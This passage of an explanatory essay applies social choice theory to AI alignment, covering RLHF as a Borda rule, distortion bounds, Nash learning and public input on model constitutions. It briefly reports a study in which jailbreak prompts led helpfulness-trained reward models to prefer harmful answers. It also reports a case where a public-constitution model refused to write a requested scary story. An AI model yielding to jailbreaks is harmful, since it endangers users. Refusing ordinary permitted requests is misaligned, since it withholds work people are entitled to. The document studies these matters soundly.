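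Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to use information about how strongly people feel. Arrow excluded this information because he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels is not enough, because the rule must also compare one person's gains with another's. If such comparisons are possible, some rules meet all of Arrow's other conditions. Suppose the tax cut is worth one unit of welfare to each of the sixty, and continuing the payments is worth two units to each of the forty. Continuing the payments then produces more total welfare, by 80 units to 60, even though the majority opposes it.

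Even if residents' welfare can be compared, someone must still choose a rule for combining it. A rule based only on the worst-off person's welfare might favour the tax cut, if the worst-off household is the one in debt this winter. The AI also needs a way to measure welfare. If it asks residents how much they care, they have an incentive to exaggerate. Asking them to grade each option from "excellent" to "terrible" is easier, and taking the median grade meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. But this works only if the grades mean the same to everybody, and one resident may grade an option "poor" when another who dislikes it just as much grades it "terrible".

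The AI could also draw one resident's ballot at random and follow it. Nobody would have a reason to lie, since a ballot would matter only if the AI drew it. The tax cut would have a 60 per cent chance and the waterworks a 40 per cent chance. Other methods rely less on chance, such as maximal lotteries, which use it only where there is no majority winner. Conitzer and colleagues point out that language models already vary their responses at random, and that on a controversial question it may be fairer not to give everyone the same answer. Over many conversations, each view would get its share. A town sets its budget only once a year, though, and having had a chance of winning would be little comfort to a resident who lost the draw. Drawing a single ballot would also give any one resident, however unusual their preference, a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the whole budget.

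### Riker, Mackie and the will of the people

Scholars disagree about how much this matters for real democracies. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that Arrow had in effect proved populist democracy impossible. Riker thought that if the result of a vote depends on the rule and on the order of the votes, there is no will of the people for a government to carry out. A delegate for a population would then have no definite will to follow.

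The political theorist Gerry Mackie replied in 2003 that Arrow's independence condition relies on a confusion about what counts as irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow explains his point with the 2000 US presidential election, in which George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader ran. The collective ranking of Gore and Bush should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, who was not a candidate. But the independence condition also rules out using what they thought of Nader, who was on the ballot. Without that condition, Arrow's theorem does not rule out a collective ranking.

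Mackie's objection is convincing as long as people vote sincerely. If the forty really would rather build a useless town hall than make the tax cut, their preference is some evidence of how much they dislike the tax cut, and a rule may reasonably take it into account. But the same rule also rewards voters who only pretend to have that preference. The political scientist Iain McLean defends independence for this reason, arguing that rules without it are grossly open to manipulation. The disagreement is therefore partly about how voters behave. Mackie's position is also supported by the fact that cycles are rare under realistic assumptions.

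Riker's worry applies more strongly to AI systems than to national elections. In an election, candidates put themselves forward and everyone can see who is running. When people compare a model's outputs, the developer's software generates the options and selects which pairs to show. The public cannot tell whether an extra option or a different set of pairs has changed the result. This is a reason for developers to disclose how they select the options as well as how they count the votes.

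### Do the theorems favour trustees?

The lack of a single popular will is a weak reason for an AI to stop trying to follow the public and use its own judgment, because a trustee faces the same problem. A trustee for 100 people has to combine their interests, which also conflict. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla's rankings of the three budgets correctly reflect how good each budget would be for them. A trustee that knew only those rankings, and compared the budgets two at a time by how many people would be better off, would end up in the same cycle. Arrow's theorem applies whether the rankings come from ballots or from an expert's assessment of what is good for each person.

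The same difficulty can arise in the trustee's own reasoning, with three criteria, such as cost, safety and fairness, in place of the three residents. If each criterion ranks the budgets differently and the trustee cannot weigh one against another, its overall judgment can cycle too. A trustee could avoid this by applying a fixed ranking whatever people want. That ranking would be consistent, but it could go against a preference that every resident shares, and consistency alone is a poor reason to accept the ranking.

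A trustee does have one advantage. Sen argued that a planner assessing people's welfare may use information that a ballot does not contain. The town's AI could examine household debts, medical needs and the likely cost of repairs, and estimate who would lose most from each budget. These estimates might be good enough to compare one household's welfare with another's, which would avoid Arrow's impossibility result because Arrow excluded such comparisons. The AI would still have to choose between maximizing total welfare and protecting the worst-off, and it could not settle that choice by consulting inspection records. A delegate could use the same estimates if the residents told it to.

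The results also don't support the trustee's side in the original dispute over the waterworks, because with two options, 60 votes to 40 is a clear instruction under May's conditions. When there are three or more options and no single answer, the natural remedy is for the residents to choose the voting rule, ideally before anyone knows which budget it will favour. As Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) note in *Axiomatic Choice*, people care about how decisions get made as well as about the outcomes. A vote between three or more rules could itself produce a cycle. But if ninety of the 100 residents supported the same rule, as they did the charter, that rule would be the majority winner. An AI that applied it would then be following their instructions, even in a year when another rule would have chosen a different budget.

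## How training on human feedback combines conflicting preferences

Suppose the town uses RLHF to train an assistant that answers questions about its budget, and all 100 residents serve as annotators, who compare the model's outputs. When someone asks what to do about the waterworks, the assistant can give one of three answers. Answer A recommends the tax cut, answer B sets out the case for each side, and answer C recommends continuing the payments. Sixty residents rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other forty rank them B, C, A.

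### From comparisons to a trained model

Annotators seldom rank a whole list, so the reward model has to learn its scores from choices between two answers to the same prompt. The usual method assumes that the scores, written r, predict these choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons published in 1952:

Probability that an annotator prefers y to z = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

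Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 per cent.

Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. Each comparison adds a loss of log(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner))), and training minimises the total. If the winner scores three points higher than the loser, the loss is about 0.05, and if it scores three points lower, the loss is about 3.05. Every annotator's choices go into the same total, so the method treats a disagreement between two residents the same way as one resident's accidental click.

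In the last stage, the developer adjusts the language model itself, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(k × r), where r is the answer's reward score and k is larger when the penalty is weaker.

### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, gives a short proof that this procedure ranks answers by Borda score. The proof covers a single prompt and assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score and that the developer knows how the annotators would choose between every pair of answers.

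When the total loss is at its minimum, its derivative with respect to each answer's score is zero. This means that the average win rate the fitted model predicts for each answer equals the answer's actual average win rate. If each answer also counts as tying with itself, all the answers face the same opponents, so each answer's predicted win rate is the same increasing function of its score. An answer with a higher actual win rate must therefore have a higher score. The average win rate is the Borda score, apart from a change of scale.

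Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). The equation behind it dates to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on ranking players in tournaments. The results of the comparisons in the town are as follows.

| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
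| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

A wins both of its contests, so it is the majority winner, but B has the highest Borda score. With A's score set at 0, the fitted scores are 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40 per cent, and that B beats C 82 per cent of the time, when B always wins. These two errors cancel, so the model's average win rate for B is correct.

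The last stage of training enlarges this small lead. Suppose the original model gave each answer a third of the time. With k at 1, the trained model gives B 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent. With k at 10, it gives B 95 per cent of the time, although sixty of the hundred residents prefer A.

B is a reasonable choice, because nobody ranks it last and forty people rank A last. The Borda rule generally rewards answers that most people find acceptable. Critics complain that it therefore favours bland answers over distinctive ones. For example, a resident who asked for advice might be dissatisfied with a balanced summary.

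### Labelling by majority first

Before fitting the scores, many prominent developers collect several judgments on each pair of answers, keep the majority's choice as the label and discard the rest as noise. In the town example, the data would then record only that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, and a reward model fitted to these labels would rank A first.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* identifies the result as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none. The labels no longer show that B beat C unanimously while A beat B by 60 to 40, and that difference had put B ahead.

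The town's assistant will therefore recommend the tax cut (answer A) or explain both sides (answer B) depending on a step that an engineer might describe as cleaning the data, even though the residents and their choices are the same in both cases. A delegate for the majority would give answer A, and a delegate seeking the broadest support would give answer B.

### Near-duplicate answers

Suppose the software also generates three paraphrases of A, and residents split evenly between any two versions of A. Each version of A now has an average win rate of 54 per cent. B's rate falls to 52 per cent, because B is now compared four times, instead of once, with an answer that sixty residents prefer. A takes first place even though no resident has changed their mind. This is another result of the Borda rule violating Arrow's independence condition, and language models make it more likely because they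 readily produce many wordings of the same answer.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward learning is not robust to such near-copies, which they call approximate clones. They also ran a small demonstration in which a language model answered the prompt "Describe Paris" and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. On the original data, the reward model gave descriptions of romance the highest average score. After they added near-copies, descriptions of art scored highest.

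Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Two near-copies split one share, so adding a copy barely changes the scores. In the Paris demonstration, the weighted method gave roughly the same scores with and without the copies.

The method needs a measure of how similar two texts are, and someone has to choose it. One measure might treat "cut taxes" and "cut taxes once the pipes are safe" as near-copies, while another might treat them as different policies. The demonstration also used simulated annotators and a single prompt. Procaccia and his co-authors acknowledge that it does not show how often clones cause problems in practice.

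### When a reward model overrules everyone

The Borda rule never ranks an answer above one that every annotator prefers. Real reward models can do this because they calculate scores from features of the text, so a change that raises one answer's score also changes the scores of others.

Suppose a reward model scores each answer by a weighted sum of only two features, detail and clarity. Sixty residents like both, and judge an answer by its detail plus three times its clarity. The other forty like clarity but dislike detail, and judge an answer by its clarity minus three times its detail.

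| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Value to each of the sixty | Value to each of the forty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −6 |

Suppose the residents compare only answers 1, 2 and 3. Answer 1 has one more unit of detail than answer 2 and beats it by 60 to 40. Answer 2 has one more unit of detail and one more of clarity than answer 3, and beats it by the same margin. Since the extra clarity made no difference to the vote, the fitted model gives clarity a weight of zero and detail a weight of about 0.27. It then scores answer 5 above answer 4, although all 100 residents prefer answer 4.

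Enough comparisons between answers 4 and 5 would correct this mistake. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that such failures can occur even when every annotator has compared every pair. The theorem covers reward models that are linear in fixed features, as in the example, and applies to the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide family of similar losses. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) showed that the failure also occurs with richer reward models. Ge and her co-authors also showed that majority labels do not prevent it, because any linear rule that uses only majority preferences must sometimes violate unanimity.

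They designed an alternative that does respect it, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains step by step. The rule builds a ranking from the top down. In each place it puts the remaining answer that wins the most majority comparisons, provided that some set of weights could produce the ranking so far and that no answer ranks above one that everybody prefers to it. A more recent paper, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), offers a practical algorithm for linear reward models that also handles incomplete data. It violates unanimity and majority preference less often than the standard method, but does not eliminate these violations.

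Annotators rarely all agree, so this failure probably affects few answers directly. It matters more because it indicates how far a trained reward model can depart from the voting rule it is supposed to approximate. Even if a developer shows that the Borda rule is fair, the company's reward model may not be.

### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and co-authors illustrate this with a company that trains an assistant for students applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 of 100 customers lose one unit of utility (a measure of how much good an outcome does someone) when the assistant mentions the grant, and the other 20 gain ten units each. Mentioning it yields a net gain of 120 units, but the trained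 assistant leaves it out because 80 of the 100 customers prefer answers without it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also showed that the standard method does rank answers by average utility if people's individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Opinions about the Pell Grant break that condition because they are much further apart than opinions about, say, essay tips. The researchers also warn that giving extreme preferences full weight could let a small group with very intense wishes control the model.

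Hidden context is anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as differences between the annotators or in their instructions. One study tested its effect using a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The test used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgments preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52.4 per cent of these prompts, compared with 3.7 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness judgments and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both.

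They then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range means that people judge the answer differently. When they ranked answers by the bottom of the range, the best version scored the harmful answer higher for only 13.4 per cent of the prompts, while its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 for the standard method. This works well for jailbreaks, where the objections come from the safety judgments. On a political question, this method would give whoever objected most something close to a veto.

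### How much welfare a method can lose

No method can always find the answer with the highest average utility, so *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how far short each one can fall. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get only half of the achievable average utility.

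They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with that person's utilities multiplied by a number η. The larger η is, the more consistently people choose what they prefer. At η = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99 per cent of the time. If the gap is only 0.1, they pick the better answer 62 per cent of the time. Someone who chooses inconsistently between two answers therefore cares little which one they get.

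Comparisons between answers reveal strength of preference imperfectly, because nobody can pick an answer more than 100 per cent of the time, however strongly they prefer it. Suppose 20 of 100 people value a special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80 value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. At η = 5, where η measures how strongly differences in utility affect choices, the special answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. But the special answer has an average utility of 0.20, while each of the others has 0.08. With many answers, a method that uses only these results has little chance of picking the best one and will usually deliver two fifths of the possible benefit.

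Gölz and colleagues generalise this example to show that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below (η/2) × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η), which is about 2.5 at η = 5. The table gives approximate results for large η. The last column applies when the developer limits how far the model may drift from its original behaviour, as developers normally do.

| Method | Distortion without a limit on drift | Distortion with a limit |
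|---|---|---|
| Standard training | At least η, at most of order η² | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Nash learning | η/2 | η/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | η/2 | η/2 |

The exponential figure depends on an unusual mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the original model gives. In the example behind the figure, most comparisons include one answer that the model almost never gives. The scores fit those comparisons well but rank the remaining answers, which the model does give, in the wrong order.

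One of the three, Nika Haghtalab, later helped to show that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analysed a version of standard training that caps the rewards. When the compared answers come from the same distribution as the original model's outputs, this version's distortion is proportional to η, the best possible apart from a constant factor. When the distributions differ, the distortion grows in proportion to the logarithm of the largest ratio between them.

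This makes standard training look much better than the first paper did, provided developers collect comparisons on answers their own model tends to give. But a constant-factor loss still matters to the people affected, and even the best method can lose more than half of the possible benefit when η is 5.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback does not use scores. It builds on maximal lotteries, a voting rule that assigns a probability to each option. The rule can be described as a game in which two players each choose an answer and annotators vote between the two. Each player's payoff is their margin of victory. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing answers at random that, on average, does at least as well as any opponent. If one answer wins a majority vote against every other answer, the lottery always picks it.

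If the majority preferences form a cycle, the maximal lottery gives more than one output a chance of being chosen. In Mishra's example of three outputs, output 1 beats output 2 by 10 percentage points, output 2 beats output 3 by 50, and output 3 beats output 1 by 40. The lottery gives output 1 a 50 per cent chance, output 2 a 40 per cent chance and output 3 a 10 per cent chance. Each output wins and loses equally often, on average, against this mixture.

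Nash learning applies the same idea to language models. The developer trains a model against versions of itself and rewards it for answers that annotators prefer, or that a second model predicts they would prefer. The goal is a model that no rival would beat more than half the time. Adding exact copies of an answer does not affect a maximal lottery, but adding near-copies can.

In the town, Nash learning would give answer A, the majority winner, if residents always chose according to their rankings. Suppose instead that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with η = 5, and that the sixty value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the forty value B at 1 and A at 0. The sixty then often pick B by accident. A wins only 38 per cent of its comparisons with B, so Nash learning gives B, which has the higher average utility.

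So the guarantee depends on people choosing inconsistently when they care little. This is plausible when people compare two similar descriptions of Paris, but less so in politics, where they may hold a firm opinion on a question that hardly affects them and give the same answer every time.

Low distortion for a population also does not guarantee low distortion for each group in it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended Nash learning to systems that can vary their answers based on information about the user. Their method achieves the same optimal bound for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison from each person. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

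A chatbot could use this method to mention the Pell Grant only to students who might qualify. The town cannot tailor its budget to each resident in this way, because its decision on whether to fund the waterworks applies to everyone.

### Asking each person more than once

With one comparison per person, a developer cannot distinguish a town where everybody is indifferent between two answers from a town where half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other, because both produce a 50-50 split. If the same people compared the two answers again, the indifferent ones would often switch and the others would not.

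In the earlier example with 20 people who cared intensely, about 62 per cent of residents would choose the same way twice when the special answer was one of the pair, compared with 50 per cent for any other pair. The developer would learn that some people had strong feelings about the special answer, but not whether they loved or hated it. People may also repeat an answer because they remember giving it, so questions about different pairs are more useful.

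*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports recent results showing that two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out what types of people the population contains and in what proportions, if each person's utility is a linear function of an answer's features and some mild conditions hold. The developer can then choose between maximising average utility and pursuing a more egalitarian goal, which isn't possible with only one comparison per annotator. The egalitarian goal would favour an answer worth 2 to everybody over one worth 3 to half and 1 to the rest.

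Extra answers from each person help only if the training method takes into account which answers came from the same person. Standard training and Nash learning pool all the comparisons without tracking who made them, so the lower limit on distortion still applies to both methods however many comparisons each person makes. Keeping an anonymous label for each annotator takes very little effort, and a developer who discards it loses most of the information a second question could provide.

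### What the developer has already decided

A training objective acts as a voting rule whatever its designers intend, as An and Du observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). A company therefore takes a position by choosing the objective, even if it says that it only follows people's preferences. In the town, that rule determines whether the assistant recommends the tax cut or explains both sides.

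The developer also decides whose comparisons count. Conitzer and colleagues note that researchers have recruited annotators through the online labour platforms Mechanical Turk and Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, among other sources. They recommend instead selecting a representative group from everyone the system will affect, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies.

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, analyses when a sample can represent a population. Each data point pairs one person with one issue. For questions with two possible answers, Qiu shows that with enough randomly drawn pairs, a model's rate of agreement with the sample will be close to its rate for the whole population. More complex models require more pairs. The guarantee fails if the people come from a labour platform, and a larger sample from the same platform only gives a more precise estimate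 of what its workers think.

In Rehfeld's terms, the assistant relies on the residents' judgment about the answers and on the developer's judgment about how to combine them. It is not a pure delegate, because its answer depends on decisions that no resident made. The developer's choices do not make it a trustee either, since the developer may never have considered what would be good for the residents.

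A developer could show this with modest effort by fitting the same comparisons under several rules and publishing the questions on which the winner changes. The residents would then see that the waterworks question is one of them and could decide whether they want a recommendation or a summary.

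## Public input into the rules of a shared model

A developer can also ask people directly what rules a shared model should follow, instead of inferring their wishes from comparisons of answers. This became practical once developers began to write such rules down. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, the rules are a list of principles called a constitution. A language model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training then uses these choices much as RLHF uses people's choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) counts the written constitution as an advantage over RLHF, because anyone can read it and argue about it, while the choices of hired annotators are opaque. But a small group of developers chose Anthropic's original principles.

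### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public what principles an AI model should follow. They recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They admitted only people who already knew something about generative AI, because pilots without that filter had produced poor data.

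Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on proposed rules, using a version of Polis, an online platform for gathering opinions. The organisers wrote 21 rules to start the process, and after 30 votes participants could add their own. Participants submitted 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant submissions, which left 275.

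One of the statements they removed was "The AI should report illegal activity". They reasoned that a constitution could not give the model any means of reporting a crime. That was fair for a chatbot that could only write replies, but an AI agent with access to email could report a crime, and the public might have strong views on whether it should.

The software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The organisers then ranked the statements by a score called group-aware consensus:

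Group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement scores 0.81 if 90 per cent of each group agrees with it. It scores 0.5 if everyone in one group agrees but only half of the other does, even if the second group is much smaller. This scoring is meant to stop a large group from imposing rules that a smaller one rejects.

Suppose the town used this method to write rules for its budget assistant, and the software put the sixty in one group and the forty in the other. "Recommend the tax cut" and "recommend continuing the payments" would each score 1 × 0 = 0, because each group can block the other's rule. The constitution would therefore contain nothing about the waterworks, the question that divides the town most. The residents would have left that decision to the model, which would have to answer from vaguer principles, such as being balanced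 or helpful.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The objection holds for minorities smaller than the two groups that the software detects. If 5 per cent of each group opposed a rule that everyone else supported, the rule would still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and pass easily. The objection is not quite right for the two groups themselves, because a bare majority cannot pass anything over the other group's opposition.

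The organisers kept the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. They matched that number mainly to reduce the risk that training would fail. The lowest score among them was 0.723, so a statement with 84 per cent support in both groups would have fallen short. More than half of the 275 statements did not qualify. One excluded statement said that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another said that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The organisers had written both to make sure that voters saw some controversial options.

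Merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions to the model produced 75 principles. About half overlapped in substance with Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight than Anthropic's on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

### What the public constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by Anthropic and the other based on public input. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models' harmlessness scores differed by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to one model winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues write that this difference favours Anthropic's constitution,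 but their results table labels the score "harmfulness", which would reverse the conclusion.

The public model's answers were also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, for both conservatives and liberals. This is probably because it declined to give an opinion more often, as principles about impartiality would lead it to do. In Pitkin's terms, following the public's instructions made the model a slightly worse descriptive representative.

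Some principles had effects that the voters may not have expected. One was that the model should choose the "least scary" response. When someone asked the public model for a very scary story about death, it refused, while the other model wrote one. Participants had voted on short general statements without seeing examples of how a model would apply them. Huang and colleagues suggest showing such examples in future exercises.

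The researchers did not measure how closely the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that nobody had yet done so for a constitutional model. The public also did not say what the model should do when two principles conflict. For example, in a medical emergency, the principle of withholding uncertain information could conflict with that of being as helpful as possible. The participants approved both, so the model's choice between them depends on its training rather than their votes.

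### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) offered the first draft as a way to help people understand and discuss the choices behind a model's behaviour. OpenAI then ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*) and a fuller exercise the following year.

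OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and could read English. Roughly a third lived in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI then tried to work out principles from these responses, whereas Huang and colleagues had asked for principles directly and hoped that good answers would follow.

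The company had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec, then compared its rankings with people's. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent agreement rate is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it appears. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, so its agreement with people might have come partly from that data rather than from the Spec. An average can also hide a dissatisfied minority. If nine tenths of participants agreed with the ranker 85 per cent of the time and the remaining tenth only 35 per cent of the time, the average would still be 80 per cent.

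OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher realised from one conversation that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed, but no researcher could read a million people's answers this way.

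The company then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It had said in advance that public input was less likely to change the rules with the highest authority in the Spec. Reviewers considered risks that a participant could not see from one answer, such as a permissive rule letting someone manipulate voters on a large scale.

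This is Madison's argument about a representative who knows of circumstances that his constituents do not. The argument is serious here because a reply that seems harmless in one conversation may do damage in a million. But Madison's constituents could learn of the decision and vote the representative out. OpenAI did not go back to the participants to ask whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, or whether the reviewers' concerns would have changed their minds. OpenAI therefore acted as a trustee, using the survey as advice and keeping the decision for itself.

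OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment, although the Spec it published in October 2026 also leaves more to the models' own judgment.

### The Habermas Machine

In both exercises people gave their views separately and had no chance to object to the final text. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine lets a group criticise and revise a shared statement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on questions of British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A developer could use the same procedure to write rules for a chatbot.

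Each person in a group of about five first writes a private opinion. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show. Participants then rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised drafts, and the group votes again.

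The experiments involved 5,734 people. In 75 groups, one participant was trained to act as the mediator and promised a bonus for writing the statements the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and their statements were somewhat shorter, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative. According to the article's opening summary, the judges also rated them as fairer, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements were fair or included the minority's view.

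After deliberation, groups were closer to unanimity, with the gap between the shares on each side of a question widening by about eight percentage points on average. This did not happen in a comparison experiment in which people only read each other's opinions. Tessler and colleagues found similar results with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent.

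The researchers also measured how far each statement leaned towards the minority. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their views a weight of 0.29. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 0.36. Yet participants moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. A minority may gain influence over the wording while losing supporters. Whether this is fair depends on whether its members changed their minds for good reasons or because a well-written compromise made their position look unreasonable.

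The Habermas Machine does not check facts. If none of the town's residents had seen the inspection records, it could help them agree on a statement that ignored the pipes, and nothing in the procedure would correct them. The 200-person trial also had no expert testimony, unlike many citizens' assemblies. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. People using the Habermas Machine write to a computer instead of talking to each other, and Tessler and colleagues accept that participants may lose non-verbal cues and the chance to form relationships. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that there has been relatively little experimental work on how well such tools perform.

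### Generative social choice

A single statement may not represent people who firmly disagree. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that instead produces a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the population. The method uses a language model to write new statements that a set of people would support and to predict how highly each person would rate a statement they have never seen.

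Suppose the organisers want five statements from the 100 residents, so that each will represent 20 people. The process works as follows:

1. The model looks for a statement that at least 20 people would rate highly. More exactly, it tries to make the twentieth-highest rating as high as possible.
2. The process adds that statement to the list and assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings.
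3. It sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

If the residents disagree only about the tax cut, this gives three statements for the cut and two for the waterworks.

The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. If all members of a group of at least 20 residents would rate the same possible statement "excellent" or better, at least one of them must receive a statement that he or she rates "excellent" or better. The same holds for every other rating level.

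The proof starts with the first member of such a group to receive a statement. When the model chose that statement, the whole group was still waiting, so it could have chosen the one that all of them rate "excellent". The model always picks the statement whose twentieth-highest rating is best, so its choice must have at least 20 ratings of "excellent" or better. The 20 people who received the statement, including that member, all gave it such a rating.

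This protects groups from being ignored completely, but only one member has to benefit. The protection also depends on the length of the list. If the organisers asked for two statements instead of five, each would have to represent 50 people, and the forty would be too few to claim one. The first statement would represent 50 supporters of the tax cut. The second would have to represent the other ten and all of the forty, and would probably be a vague compromise. An organiser could therefore remove the case for the waterworks by asking for a shorter list.

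The guarantee assumes that the model performs both tasks perfectly. In a trial on abortion policy, its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Fish and colleagues used written answers from 100 US residents to produce five statements, then asked a new sample of 100 to rate them. When they divided these people equally among the statements, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for a simpler method, which gave a model all the answers and asked for five statements in one step. Most of the proportional procedure's benefit may therefore have come from having a capable model write several statements.

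In another pilot, the same team applied the method to the rules of a shared model. The pilot used a survey of several hundred people to produce five statements on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users.

The successor to this work, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), deals with imperfect models and with statements of different lengths. It gives the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A list with one sentence for each opinion would misleadingly suggest that they were equally common. The paper's method instead divides a total word limit in proportion to support, so the nine receive nine tenths of the words.

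A weaker guarantee provably holds when the model makes mistakes. If the model finds statements with only half as much support as the best possible ones, a group must be twice as large before the guarantee applies. If its predictions of people's ratings can be wrong by one level, members of a group may end up with a statement two levels worse than the guarantee would otherwise allow.

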